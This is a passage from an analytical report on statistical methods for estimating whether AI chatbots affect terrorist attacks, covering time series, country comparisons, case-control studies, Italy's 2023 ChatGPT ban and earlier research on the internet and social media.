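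The reverse can happen if chatbot companies' alerts mostly stop careless novices. Suppose 20 attacks by capable attackers kill two people each and 30 attacks by novices kill 10 people in total, for an average of one death per attack. If alerts prevent 15 of the novices' attacks and five of the deaths, total deaths fall from 50 to 45, but the average rises to about 1.3 per attack.

In Burkina Faso, total deaths from terrorism fell in 2025 while deaths per attack rose to 14.3, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. The average rose partly because attacks on police and soldiers became deadlier. The number of these attacks fell from 40 to 34, but they killed about 50% more people. No one has shown that chatbots contributed to these changes.

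Analysts should therefore publish the number of attacks above each threshold alongside the share. In the table of invented numbers, the increase is visible in the count of 18 deadly attacks but not in the 22.5 percent share. Analysts should also compare attackers who had similar training and experience, judged by what each could do before using AI. Grouping attackers by the skill they showed in the attack would hide any improvement that came from AI, because a novice who became competent with a chatbot's help would count as experienced.

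## Comparing periods and countries

Counts, deaths and sophistication scores can show that attacks changed after chatbots spread. To attribute the change to chatbots, an analyst also has to estimate what would have happened without them. Three standard methods make this estimate by comparing periods or countries. An interrupted time series uses the country's own past, difference-in-differences uses another country, and synthetic control uses a weighted average of several other countries. No published study appears to apply any of these methods to chatbots and terrorism, but economists have used them to study hijackings, hate crimes and the effect of a chatbot ban on programmers.

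### Interrupted time series

In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the years before a change, extends it into the years after, and compares the extension with what happened. A common version for counts is

ln(expected attacks) = a + b × t + c × A + d × s

Here t is time, A is 0 before the change and 1 afterward, and s is the time since the change. The earlier trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. If c is 0.10, attacks jumped by about 10.5 percent, because e^0.10 is 1.105.

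The method works only if the old trend would have continued without AI and nothing else that affects attacks changed at the same time. The West recorded 137 attacks from 2023 to 2025, and the effect of chatbots on that number depends almost entirely on which trend the analyst extends:

| Assumed course without chatbots | Expected attacks, 2023–2025 | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| The average for 2007–2022 continues | 246 | 44% fall |
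| The 2022 level continues | 153 | 10% fall |
| The decline from 2017 to 2022 continues | 95 | 44% rise |

An analyst cannot tell from the counts alone which row is right. One way to test the model is to pretend that chatbots arrived in an earlier year, such as 2018. If the model still finds a large "effect", it cannot separate AI's influence from ordinary changes in the number of attacks. A model fitted to the Western series would probably fail this test. Attacks rose until 2017 and then fell by about 70 percent in five years, so anything that began in 2018 would seem to have prevented many attacks when compared with a trend fitted to the rise.

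### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that AI reached with the change over the same period in a place that it did not reach. For attack rates, the estimate is a ratio of two ratios:

R = (exposed after ÷ exposed before) ÷ (unexposed after ÷ unexposed before)

Suppose attacks rise from 40 to 50 in a country with chatbots and from 20 to 22 in a country without them. R is then 1.25 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.14.

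Dividing by the second country's change removes anything that affects both countries in the same proportion, such as a distant war that inspires attackers in each. It also removes fixed differences in what countries call terrorism. If Italy classifies twice as large a share of its arson attacks as terrorism as Germany does, the factor of two applies to Italy's counts in both periods and cancels. Changes in how a country records attacks still affect the result. When France sent Europol three years of separatist attacks at once, it created a jump that would have looked like a real increase under this method.

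The comparison is also less precise, because all four counts vary by chance. The standard error of the log of R is

√(1/40 + 1/50 + 1/20 + 1/22) ≈ 0.37

so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.55 to 2.37. The data would fit a 45 percent fall as well as a doubling.

The method assumes that attack rates in the two countries would have followed parallel trends if AI had reached neither. Analysts usually check whether the trends were parallel in the years before AI arrived, and whether the method finds an effect between two of those years. These checks are weak when attacks are few, because the trends can differ a great deal without the difference being statistically significant.

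For AI, the harder problem is finding an unexposed country, because ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that China, Russia and North Korea had banned it by early 2023, but none of them is a good comparison for France or the United States. Russia is at war, North Korea publishes no credible figures on terrorism, and China has capable chatbots of its own. An analyst could instead compare places that adopted chatbots quickly with places that adopted them slowly, but fast adopters also tend to be richer and younger, which may itself affect violence.

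### Synthetic control

When no single country is a good match, an analyst can combine several into a synthetic one. Suppose a country had 10, 14 and 12 attacks in the three years before it banned chatbots. One neighbor had 8, 16 and 12, and another had 12 in each year. Neither neighbor matches the first country, but their average does in all three years. If the neighbors have 10 and 14 attacks in the year after the ban, the synthetic country has 12. If the real country has 9, the ratio of real to synthetic attacks is 0.75, and the ban appears to have cut attacks by a quarter.

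The analyst must assume that the mix would have kept matching the real country without the ban, and that the ban did not affect the neighbors. The standard check is to repeat the procedure for each neighbor as though it had imposed the ban. If several of these imaginary bans produce gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence that the ban had an effect. With the 26 other EU members for comparison, the country with the ban would have the largest gap by chance one time in 27, or 3.7 percent, so only the largest gap can be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold.

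The method works poorly with terrorism counts. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* lists attacks in only 14 EU states in 2024, and six of those had just one. Italy had 20, more than any other member, so no weighted average of the other members' counts can equal Italy's. Using attacks per million people would avoid this problem, but a single attack would then give Malta, with just over half a million people, a rate several times Italy's.

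Synthetic control also cannot measure the effect of AI's arrival in general, because almost every country that could be used for comparison got chatbots too. It is better suited to studying a national ban or new law that changes access in one country but not in its neighbors.

### Measuring exposure to AI

All three designs need a measure of who had access to AI and when. There are several candidates:

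| Measure | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Exact and public | Few people use a new model at first, and most countries get it at once |
| National restrictions | Some countries have access and others do not | People evade them, and the countries differ in other ways |
| Outages | Their timing has nothing to do with politics | Most are far too short |
| Weekly users | Follows gradual adoption | World totals reveal little about would-be attackers in one country |
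| Changes in safeguards | Closest to what companies and legislators can control | Attackers can switch to another model |

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion, which may include users of its other products. Because use kept growing, no date clearly marks the start of the exposed period.

Suppose that 5 percent of would-be attackers use chatbots in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third, and that chatbots make their users 50 percent more likely to attack. By the formula R = 1 + p(r − 1), attacks are 2.5 percent higher in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. An analyst who looked for a single jump in November 2022 would find an average rise of 11 percent over the three years, about half the third-year effect, and would see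 almost no change at that date.

Islamic State's supporters also took up AI in stages. Broekaert and Clarke date their first experiments to about 2023 and note that a technology outlet run by supporters published advice on using ChatGPT safely in August 2023. Supporters were still arguing in 2024 about whether their religion permitted such tools, and the group's Afghan branch first gave guidance on AI in June 2025. Any of these dates could serve as the start of the period with AI. Broekaert and Clarke also write that terrorists typically experiment badly with a technology before they learn to use it well, so an effect on attacks could come years after a model's release.

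Instead of a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on a chosen date, an analyst can use the measured share of people who use chatbots, preferably in the attackers' own country and age group. But chatbot use has mostly risen, as have several other things since 2023, and a handful of yearly attack counts is too few to show which of these trends the attacks followed.

Country comparisons have a different weakness, which is that people can get around a government's restrictions. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and an open-weight model keeps working on its owner's computer whatever the government blocks. Suppose 40 percent of would-be attackers use chatbots in an open country and 25 percent manage to use them in a restricted one. If chatbots again make users 50 percent more likely to attack, attacks are 20 percent higher in the open country than they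 would be without chatbots, and 12.5 percent higher in the restricted one. The comparison gives 1.20 ÷ 1.125, or about 1.07, so it shows a 7 percent increase when the actual increase in the open country is 20 percent.

Chatbot outages allow a more precisely timed comparison, but attacks are too rare for a short outage to reveal an effect. The West has about one attack every seven days. Even if chatbots were necessary for every attack, an analyst would need about three weeks of complete outages for the absence of attacks to be statistically significant. An outage might also just delay an attack, since a plotter can wait a few hours and ask again.

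### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is in principle a good natural experiment, because the reasons for it were unrelated to violence. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed the ban on March 31 after a data breach and reinstated the service on April 28, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the conditions for lifting the ban, which concerned transparency and the legal basis for using people's data.

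The ban lasted 28 days, and the expected number of attacks in that time depends on the yearly total. Security Management's *EU Terror Incidents Increased in 2023 as Groups Leveraged Societal Divisions* puts Italy's total for 2023 at 30. The total fell to 20 in 2024 and, according to ASIS International, to 11 in 2025.

| Attacks per year | Expected in 28 days | Chance of no attacks if the ban had no effect |
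|---|---|---|
| 30 (2023) | 2.3 | 10% |
| 20 (2024) | 1.5 | 22% |
| 11 (2025) | 0.8 | 43% |

Even at the 2023 rate, four weeks with no attacks would not have been significant at the 5 percent level, so no outcome could have shown that the ban reduced terrorism. If ChatGPT had been doubling the number of attacks, the ban would have cut the expected number from 2.3 to about 1.2. The ban would have had to last about ten months to give an 80 percent chance of detecting that halving, even if the attack rate otherwise varied only by chance.

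The true effect was surely much smaller, because ChatGPT was only four months old. If a tenth of would-be attackers already used it and it doubled their chance of attacking, the ban would have prevented about 0.2 attacks. Attackers who struck in April may also have finished planning in March. Italy's attacks in 2025 were all left-wing or anarchist, so a result from Italy might not apply to jihadists in France.

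Even a four-week ban on chatbots across all Western countries in 2025 would have provided limited evidence about their effect on attacks. About four attacks would have been expected in that time if the ban had no effect, so only a fall to zero would have been statistically significant.

Researchers were able to measure an effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on programmers, who produce far more data than terrorists do. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, Italians became about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, and then recovered. As a negative control, they checked GitHub activities that ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found no change. A terrorism study would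 also need a negative control, an outcome that AI could not plausibly affect.

They also used synthetic control to study evasion, comparing Italy with the other EU countries. On the first working day, the share of Google searches about VPNs in Italy was 52 percentage points higher than the synthetic estimate. Over the week, the number of people using Tor bridges, which hide a user's connection to an anonymity network, was about a tenth higher. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they note that they could not get daily data on actual VPN use, so nobody knows what share of Italians kept their access.

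Even for programmers, the result depended on the measure and the period. According to *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), the later paper compared the four days before the ban with the four days after and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of work. Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. They argue that a sudden loss of access is better evidence than gradual adoption, because people who adopt a tool early may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. The argument holds for terrorism too, but a 6.4 percent change was detectable only because tens of thousands of people wrote code week after week.

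### What earlier studies were able to detect

The nearest precedent for a clear effect on terrorism is the introduction of metal detectors at American airports. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) used interrupted time series to assess four counter-terrorism policies and found metal detectors the most successful. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that terrorists shifted from hijackings to other attacks after the detectors were introduced. It also found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws and an air raid on Libya, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Because the method does not find an effect for every policy, its positive result for metal detectors is more credible.

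CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports pooled results from five studies of airport security. Tighter security meant about 6 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period studied. The effect on the two combined was not significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so their results are far from independent.

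The effect of metal detectors on attacks is easier to measure than the effect of chatbots. Airports introduced the detectors on a known date, every passenger had to walk through them, and they directly targeted one kind of attack that was common at the time. Chatbots spread slowly, people choose whether to use them and can get around national blocks with a VPN, and they might help a little with many kinds of attack.

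Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied whether Facebook spread violence against refugees in Germany. They collected data on 3,335 anti-refugee incidents across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. About two-thirds were damage to refugee homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 arsons. They counted the posts mentioning refugees each week on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, and estimated how many people in each municipality used that page.

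When posts about refugees increased nationally, attacks on refugees rose more in places with many users of the AfD's Facebook page. That could reflect local attitudes, so Müller and Schwarz looked at eight weeks with major Facebook outages. In those weeks, the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared, and attacks were about 40 percent lower. Posts on the AfD page about Islam, Jews or the EU did not predict attacks on refugees, which suggests that the pattern did not just reflect general hostility to minorities.

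The study could detect a 40 percent drop because there were normally about 30 incidents a week. Over eight weeks, that drop removed almost 100 of an expected 240 incidents. The West would normally have about eight terrorist attacks in eight weeks, and the same drop would leave about five. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer attacks about 19 percent of the time.

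Part of the German evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Müller and Schwarz also studied 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage during a particular week, and found 70 percent less anti-refugee violence. But at the average rate, we would expect only about two incidents in 313 weeks of this kind, so the result depends on very few events. To test whether it was a coincidence, they assigned outages at random 500 times. The real internet outages gave a stronger result than 97 percent of the random sets, and the real Facebook outages gave a stronger result than 95 percent. Coincidence is therefore unlikely but possible.

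In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) raise the further objection that violence may only have moved to days with more hateful posts. Outages lasting a few days cannot show whether social media adds to violence over several years. To test that, they needed lasting differences between places, which they found in the history of VK, Russia's largest social network.

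Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while he was a student in St. Petersburg, and its first users were mostly his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home joined early, so cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users long afterward. Economists call the number of students from each city in those years an instrument, because it affects the outcome only by changing exposure. Some cities might always send more students to that university, so the researchers also controlled for the number of students several years older and younger than Durov.

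The study covered victims of hate crimes in 625 cities from 2007 to 2015. In cities where a nationalist party had been most popular in 2003, 10 percent more VK use led to 21.7 percent more hate crime. In cities where the party had little support, there was no effect. There was also no clear effect across all the cities, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. From 2004 to 2006, mostly before VK existed, the same cities showed no significant increase.

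VK might have made hate crimes easier for record-keepers to find, much as chat logs make AI use easier to find. Bursztyn and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because their results were stronger in larger cities, where reporting should depend less on social media. A study of AI could use the same approach and look for a historical accident that made some places adopt chatbots early, such as a phone company giving away subscriptions in only some regions. Their results also suggest that chatbots could increase violence in places with many potential extremists even if the national average barely moved.

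A change in safeguards could provide another test. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) used difference-in-differences to study a German law that requires large social media companies to remove hateful posts within 24 hours. Tweets about refugees by far-right users became 4 percent less toxic, and Bursztyn and colleagues report that hate crimes also fell. If a company suddenly made a popular chatbot refuse more requests and published the date, the change would be as clearly dated as the German law, but there would be far fewer terrorist attacks to study than there were hate crimes.

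David Benson, a political scientist, concluded that an earlier technology, the internet, had not increased transnational terrorism. According to *The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism* (Bailey, 2014), he argues that internet access grew around the world without a corresponding increase in completed transnational attacks. Benson thinks other analysts reason backward, starting with attacks and asking how the attackers used the internet. Since nearly everyone uses it, he writes, "it would be strange if today's terrorists did not."

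Benson's criticism also applies to lists of attackers who used ChatGPT. But his own evidence has the weakness of any before-and-after comparison, since attacks might have fallen further without the internet. He attributes most of al-Qaeda's decline to the loss of its havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, and a decline that large could hide a moderate increase caused by the internet. He also counts only attacks across borders, which leaves out most lone attackers because they strike in their own countries. The severity of attacks changed as well as their frequency. Bailey cites the economist Todd Sandler's finding that transnational attacks became rarer from the 1990s, while the share causing casualties rose from about 20 to about 50 percent.

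Benson's argument does rule out a very large effect, unless something equally large offset it. Attacks in the West have not multiplied in the first few years of chatbots, which supports a similar conclusion about those attacks, but not a stronger one.

### Rival causes since 2023

Several other changes have affected the West since chatbots became common, and an analyst using any of the three designs could mistake their effects for those of AI.

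The Gaza war began less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2024) describes calls for violence from jihadists and the far right after Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, and Israel's response. Eucrim reports that jihadist attacks in the EU, including failed and foiled ones, rose from 14 in 2023 to 24 in 2024. They stayed at 24 in 2025. The increase is small enough to be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for either explanation, though a jump followed by a plateau looks more like the effect of a war than of a technology whose use kept growing.

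Another war, between Iran and the United States and Israel, began on February 28, 2026. According to Vilches Arguello's *Iran-Linked Networks Emerged as Terror Threat Across Europe Amid Rising Regional Tensions*, Europol had already identified networks linked to Iran as a growing threat to Jewish communities and Western interests. Europol's figures end in 2025, so they cannot show whether the war led to more attacks. Anyone who compares 2026 with earlier years will have to separate the war's effect from the effect of better chatbots.

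Attackers have also become younger. Euronews reported that almost a third of the people arrested for terrorism offenses in the EU in 2024 were between 12 and 20. This trend is especially hard to separate from the effect of chatbots, because young people are also among the keenest chatbot users. Europol wrote in its 2024 report that the time between a young person's first contact with propaganda and the decision to act was getting shorter. If attackers now prepare faster than they did in 2022, chatbots could be the reason, but so could younger recruits and online groups that push them to act.

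Other technologies spread at the same time as AI assistants. Europol found that interest in 3D-printed weapons had moved beyond the far right and that extremists of several kinds were looking for manuals on drones. Broekaert and Clarke report that the New Orleans attacker scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses, used rental apps and drove an electric truck. Crediting every improvement in attackers' methods to AI would overstate chatbots' effect.

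Policing changed as well. Terrorism arrests in the EU rose from 380 in 2022 to 426 in 2023, 449 in 2024 and 486 in 2025, an increase of 28 percent in three years. If police were catching more plotters before they could act, completed attacks would fall even if chatbots were drawing more people into plotting. But arrests would also rise if there were simply more plotters to catch, so an analyst cannot correct for policing just by adding arrest figures to the model.

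## Comparing attackers, plots and methods

National attack totals mix AI's effect with the effects of wars, policing and younger recruits. Studies of individual cases avoid part of this problem, because a war can double the number of attackers without changing the share who use chatbots. But these studies need cases both with and without AI. All twelve plots that ICCT analyzed involved chatbots, so they cannot show whether plotters without chatbots did worse.

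### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts with people who have already done something (the cases) and finds similar people who have not (the controls). Researchers then look back to see how many people in each group had a given exposure, such as chatbot use. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases, and it suits terrorism because attacks are also rare. If researchers followed 100,000 chatbot users for ten years, they would probably not see any attacks.

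Suppose researchers compare 40 attackers with 80 people who held similar views but did not attack, and check who had asked a chatbot about violence. The numbers are invented:

| | Used AI | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 24 | 16 |
| Controls | 32 | 48 |

The odds of AI use are the number of users divided by the number of non-users, which is 1.5 for the attackers and 0.67 for the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

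(24 × 48) ÷ (16 × 32) = 2.25

The standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/24 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/48) ≈ 0.40

so the 95 percent interval runs from 1.04 to 4.9. These data would fit almost no association as well as a nearly fivefold one.

If the controls are typical of everyone who might have attacked, the odds ratio estimates r, the factor by which AI changes its users' chance of attacking. When a share p of would-be attackers use AI, the odds of AI use are p ÷ (1 − p) among the controls and pr ÷ (1 − p) among the attackers, and dividing one by the other leaves r. The controls also supply p, which is 32 ÷ 80, or 0.4. The overall rate ratio is then

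R = 1 + 0.4 × (2.25 − 1) = 1.5

This estimates AI's effect on the number of attacks without any count from before chatbots existed, but it is no more precise than the odds ratio. Even if p were known exactly, R could be anywhere from about 1.02 to 2.6.

Detecting a moderate effect still requires data on many attackers. If half of would-be attackers use chatbots and r is 1.5, a study with two controls per attacker needs about 290 attackers for 80 percent power, or nearly six years of Western attacks. The same effect would raise total attacks by 25 percent, and detecting that rise in national totals could take 34 years of data before the change and another 34 after it. If r were 3, about 50 attackers would be enough for the study.

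### Choosing the controls

The result depends heavily on who the controls are. Members of the public make poor controls because they differ from attackers in too many ways. Most obviously, few of them hold extremist views. Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues (2021) argue in *Faces of radicalism* that terrorists should be compared with nonviolent radicals, fewer than 1 percent of whom go on to commit terrorism offenses.

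Researchers compared the Facebook profiles of 48 Palestinians who carried out attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2018 with those of 96 nonviolent radicals, who served as controls. To find controls for most attackers, they searched for male friends of the same age from the same town and kept those who had published at least one radical post. They then coded each attacker's posts for the 100 days before the attack and his controls' posts for the same dates. A study of AI would also need to match dates, because chatbot use changes so quickly.

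About 54 percent of the attackers had posted about an earlier attack by a Facebook friend, compared with 22 percent of the controls. Wolfowicz and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 4.1 using conditional logistic regression, which compares each attacker only with his own controls and can adjust for other differences. However, the standard error implies a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 15.

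Matching controls for some confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. A 19-year-old is more likely than a 60-year-old both to use a chatbot and to attack. Isolated people may turn to a chatbot for company and to violence for other reasons. Someone who spends all day online will probably see more extremist material and use chatbots more, even if the chatbots have no influence on him. Controls should therefore resemble attackers in age, social contact and digital habits before either group started using AI. Statistical adjustment can address some of what matching misses, but a common rule of thumb is to adjust for only one variable per ten attackers, which limits a study of one year of Western attacks to about five variables.

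Close matching also creates problems. Friends often use the same technology, and an analyst can't learn anything about a chatbot's effect from a matched set in which everybody used one. If an attacker and his friend both read advice that only one of them requested, the study will wrongly count the other as unexposed.

A bigger obstacle is that chats are private. Police can search an attacker's phone, but they usually have no grounds to search the phone of a nonviolent friend. If researchers used police searches for attackers and interviews for controls, they would find more AI use among attackers even if both groups used it equally. One alternative is to compare people convicted of different terrorism offenses, since police have investigated all of them.

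### What convicted terrorists learned online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, examined how terrorists used an earlier technology. It covered cases since 1990 involving 223 jihadists and far-right extremists who had been convicted in British courts or had died carrying out attacks in the United Kingdom. Two coders worked from news reports, court documents and other public sources. When they disagreed, they went back to the sources and gave more weight to the reliable ones, ranking court transcripts highest and personal blogs lowest.

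Online activity related to radicalization or attack planning appeared in 61 percent of cases. Of the offenders, 54 percent had learned online about some aspect of what they intended to do, 32 percent had used online resources to prepare an attack, and only 10 percent had used the internet to overcome an obstacle in their planning. The share who learned online rose to 76 percent after 2012, although the yearly number of offenders did not rise substantially.

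Gill and colleagues also tested which offenders were more likely to have learned online:

| Group | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters who chose explosive devices | Other plotters | 3.34 |
| Plotters who chose government targets | Plotters who chose civilians | 4.50 |
| Far-right offenders | Jihadist offenders | 3.39 |
| Lone actors | Members of a cell | 2.64 |

Offenders who chose arson or unarmed assault were less likely to have learned online. The pattern fits the idea that people look for information when their plan requires it or they have no accomplice to ask. The result for lone actors needs checking, though, because the article's summary lists cell members as more likely to learn online.

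These odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Of those who plotted against government targets, 83 percent had learned online. An odds ratio of 4.50 implies that about 52 percent of the comparison group had done so. The first group was therefore about 1.6 times, not 4.5 times, as likely to have learned online.

The study had no comparison group of non-offenders, so it could not test whether the internet made anybody more likely to become a terrorist. The coders also rarely found a statement that somebody had not done something, so they recorded missing information as "no." This can create a false difference between groups. Suppose 60 percent of bombers and 60 percent of knife attackers use chatbots, but investigators report this use for 90 percent of those bombers and 50 percent of those knife attackers. The recorded shares are then 54 and 30 percent, which gives an odds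 ratio of 2.7. A study of AI should have separate codes for "looked and found none" and "not known."

A later British study had better sources. Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, in *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning*, or committing an attack, used confidential risk assessments of 377 people convicted in England and Wales. They compared a group who had looked up tactical information with two other groups:

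| Main internet use | People | Had planned or committed an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tactical information | 33 | 86% |
| Read about ideology only | 67 | 30% |
| Spread propaganda or talked with fellow extremists | 275 | 21% |

The odds of having planned or committed an attack were about 14 times as high in the tactical group as in the group that only read about ideology. But people who have decided to attack look for tactical information because of that decision. The searches may also have helped prosecutors prove a plan existed. A study of chatbots would have the same problem, so it should record whether each person had chosen a target or begun preparing before asking for help. The groups also overlapped, because 48 of the 275 people in the third group had looked up tactical information.

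### Comparing completed and foiled plots

Police usually search the devices of both attackers and people arrested for plotting, so researchers could compare AI use in completed attacks and foiled plots. If AI helps plotters succeed, AI use should be more common in the completed attacks.

The number of cases would be small. More than a decade of assessments gave Schumann and colleagues 31 people who completed an attack and 78 whose plans the authorities intercepted. According to ISD's *Islamic State group activity in the US in 2025* (2026), supporters of the group carried out two attacks in the United States in 2025, and authorities disrupted five other plots. Even if both attackers had used AI and none of the five groups of plotters had, the probability of that result by chance would be one in 21, or 4.8 percent. Any less extreme split would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

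Chat logs also affect which plots become known. Suppose 100 plotters use AI and 100 do not, and AI makes no difference to what they do. In each group, 20 carry out an attack, police stop 30, and 50 give up without anyone noticing. Chat logs then lead police to 25 of the AI users who would have given up. The known plots are:

| | Completed | Foiled | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 20 | 55 | 27% |
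| Non-users | 20 | 30 | 40% |

AI users' odds of completing an attack seem 45 percent lower, but the same number of them carried out attacks. Researchers should record how police first learned of each plot and repeat the analysis without the plots found through chat logs. Excluding those plots gives the right answer in this example, but in practice some of the plotters would have gone on to attack, so excluding them would hide attacks that AI companies' alerts had prevented. Comparing the two analyses shows how much the answer depends on what those plotters would have done if they hadn't been caught.

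An AI company's policy on alerting the police can determine whether a case is counted as an attack or a foiled plot. If OpenAI had alerted the police when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, the same chats might have become evidence about a foiled plot.

### Younger plotters and lone attackers

The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that authorities foiled 97 percent of plots involving minors between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68 percent of adult-only plots. The 97 percent figure represents 30 of 31 jihadist plots in Europe, so it is not a rate for all young extremists. The Institute suggests that minors are more likely to give themselves away through careless communication, online activity or changes in behavior that parents and teachers notice.

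If the share of plots involving minors rose from 10 to 50 percent and these rates stayed the same, the overall foil rate would rise from 71 to 82.5 percent. An analyst might attribute the rise to alerts from chatbot companies or to bad advice from chatbots, when only the plotters' ages had changed.

Age can also distort a comparison within a single year if minors use chatbots more. The next table combines the Institute's foil rates with invented numbers of plots:

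| | Plots with AI | Foiled | Plots without AI | Foiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors involved | 80 | 97% | 20 | 97% |
| Adults only | 30 | 68% | 70 | 68% |
| All plots | 110 | 89% | 90 | 74% |

AI makes no difference to the share of plots foiled in either age group, but police foil 89 percent of all plots with AI and only 74 percent of those without. Analysts can avoid mistaking this gap for an effect of AI by comparing minors with minors and adults with adults. But only one of the 31 plots involving minors ended in a completed attack, so they could learn very little about what helps a minor succeed.

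Acting alone can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The Institute finds that lone actors in the West were three times as likely to carry out an attack successfully as groups of two or more. If lone actors also use chatbots more because they have nobody else to ask, AI will seem to help plotters succeed even if it has no effect. Gill and colleagues found that lone actors were more likely to learn online, but so were people who met other extremists in person. Researchers should record separately whether someone planned to attack alone and whether he had such contacts.

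### Comparing methods of attack

If chatbots raise attack rates by supplying knowledge, they should increase attacks that require scarce knowledge more than attacks almost anybody could carry out. Simple attacks can therefore serve as a negative control. A war or a new extremist movement might increase both simple and difficult attacks, but a chatbot's technical advice should mainly increase difficult ones.

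The calculation is the same as for difference-in-differences, with methods in place of countries. Suppose attempts that require scarce knowledge rise from 8 to 14 between two periods, while simple attacks rise from 40 to 42. (These numbers are invented.) The ratio of the two changes is

(14 ÷ 8) ÷ (42 ÷ 40) ≈ 1.67

Attempts with difficult methods grew 67 percent more than simple attacks, a ratio of 1.67. But there were so few difficult attempts that the 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from 0.63 to 4.4, so chance could explain the difference.

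Analysts should sort methods into the two groups by the knowledge each required before chatbots, and do so before seeing the results. They should count failed attempts too, because a chatbot might persuade more novices to try a difficult method without helping them succeed. They should also check that knowledge, rather than materials, was the main obstacle to each difficult method.

A registered plan could predict that the ratio will exceed 1.25, and that the increase will come mainly from AI users without relevant training. Several results would count against this prediction:

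- The whole interval for the ratio lies below 1.25.
- Difficult attacks increase just as much among people who did not use AI.
- The increase begins before chatbots could have given useful help.
- The new attackers already had the necessary skills.

An interval as wide as 0.63 to 4.4 would neither support nor defeat it.

AI could have affected terrorism even if the prediction fails. Chatbots can also encourage an attacker, help him choose a target or shorten his preparation, all of which could increase simple attacks such as stabbings. If AI raised simple and difficult attacks by 20 percent each, the ratio would be 1. Simple attacks are therefore a good negative control for the effect of technical knowledge, but a poor one for the effect of encouragement.

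Substitution between methods can exaggerate the result. If 40 people would have used a simple method and ten a difficult one, but three of the 40 switch to the difficult method, the counts become 37 and 13. The ratio of difficult to simple attempts is then 1.41 times what it would have been, although difficult attempts rose by only 30 percent and the total did not change. Analysts should therefore publish the count for each group as well as the ratio.

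Other causes can also affect one group of methods more than the other. The Institute notes that Islamic State encouraged attacks with vehicles and knives, which made it easier for teenagers to take part. A similar campaign could increase simple attacks and hide an effect of AI on difficult ones. Stricter controls on materials could also hide that effect by making difficult attacks rarer.

### Tracing AI's part in a single attack

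A detailed investigation of one attack can sometimes show what a chatbot contributed. Investigators would put the attacker's chats, searches, purchases, messages and travel on a single timeline. For each useful answer from the chatbot, they would ask what the attacker already knew, where else he had looked, whether the answer corrected a mistake, and what he did next.

The order of events matters in judging whether online material influenced an attacker. Gill and colleagues describe Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in May 2010. She told police that an online video had made her understand that she had a duty to fight. She said she reached this conclusion in April and began preparing soon afterward. That sequence is consistent with the video having influenced her, but it depends on her own account. For most of the 14 percent of offenders who turned to violence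 after seeing something online, the researchers could not tell how much time had passed or whether the offenders had seen extremist material before.

Chat logs with exact times could provide better evidence of whether an attack would have happened without the AI.

| Evidence | Suggests AI was necessary | Suggests AI was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | No relevant training, and earlier attempts failed | Training or work experience covered the task |
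| Other sources | He had searched elsewhere without success | He had already found the same information |
| Errors | The chatbot corrected a mistake that would have stopped him | It repeated his mistakes or added new ones |
| Steps taken | He changed his plan to follow the answer | He had taken the step before he asked |
| Alternatives | He had no other workable plan | A simpler method was available, and he was willing to use it |
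| Commitment | He had given up before the chats persuaded him to continue | He had already chosen a target and a date |

A refusal or a closed account can be especially informative, because investigators can see whether the plotter found the same help elsewhere. If he found it within an hour, he probably did not need the first chatbot.

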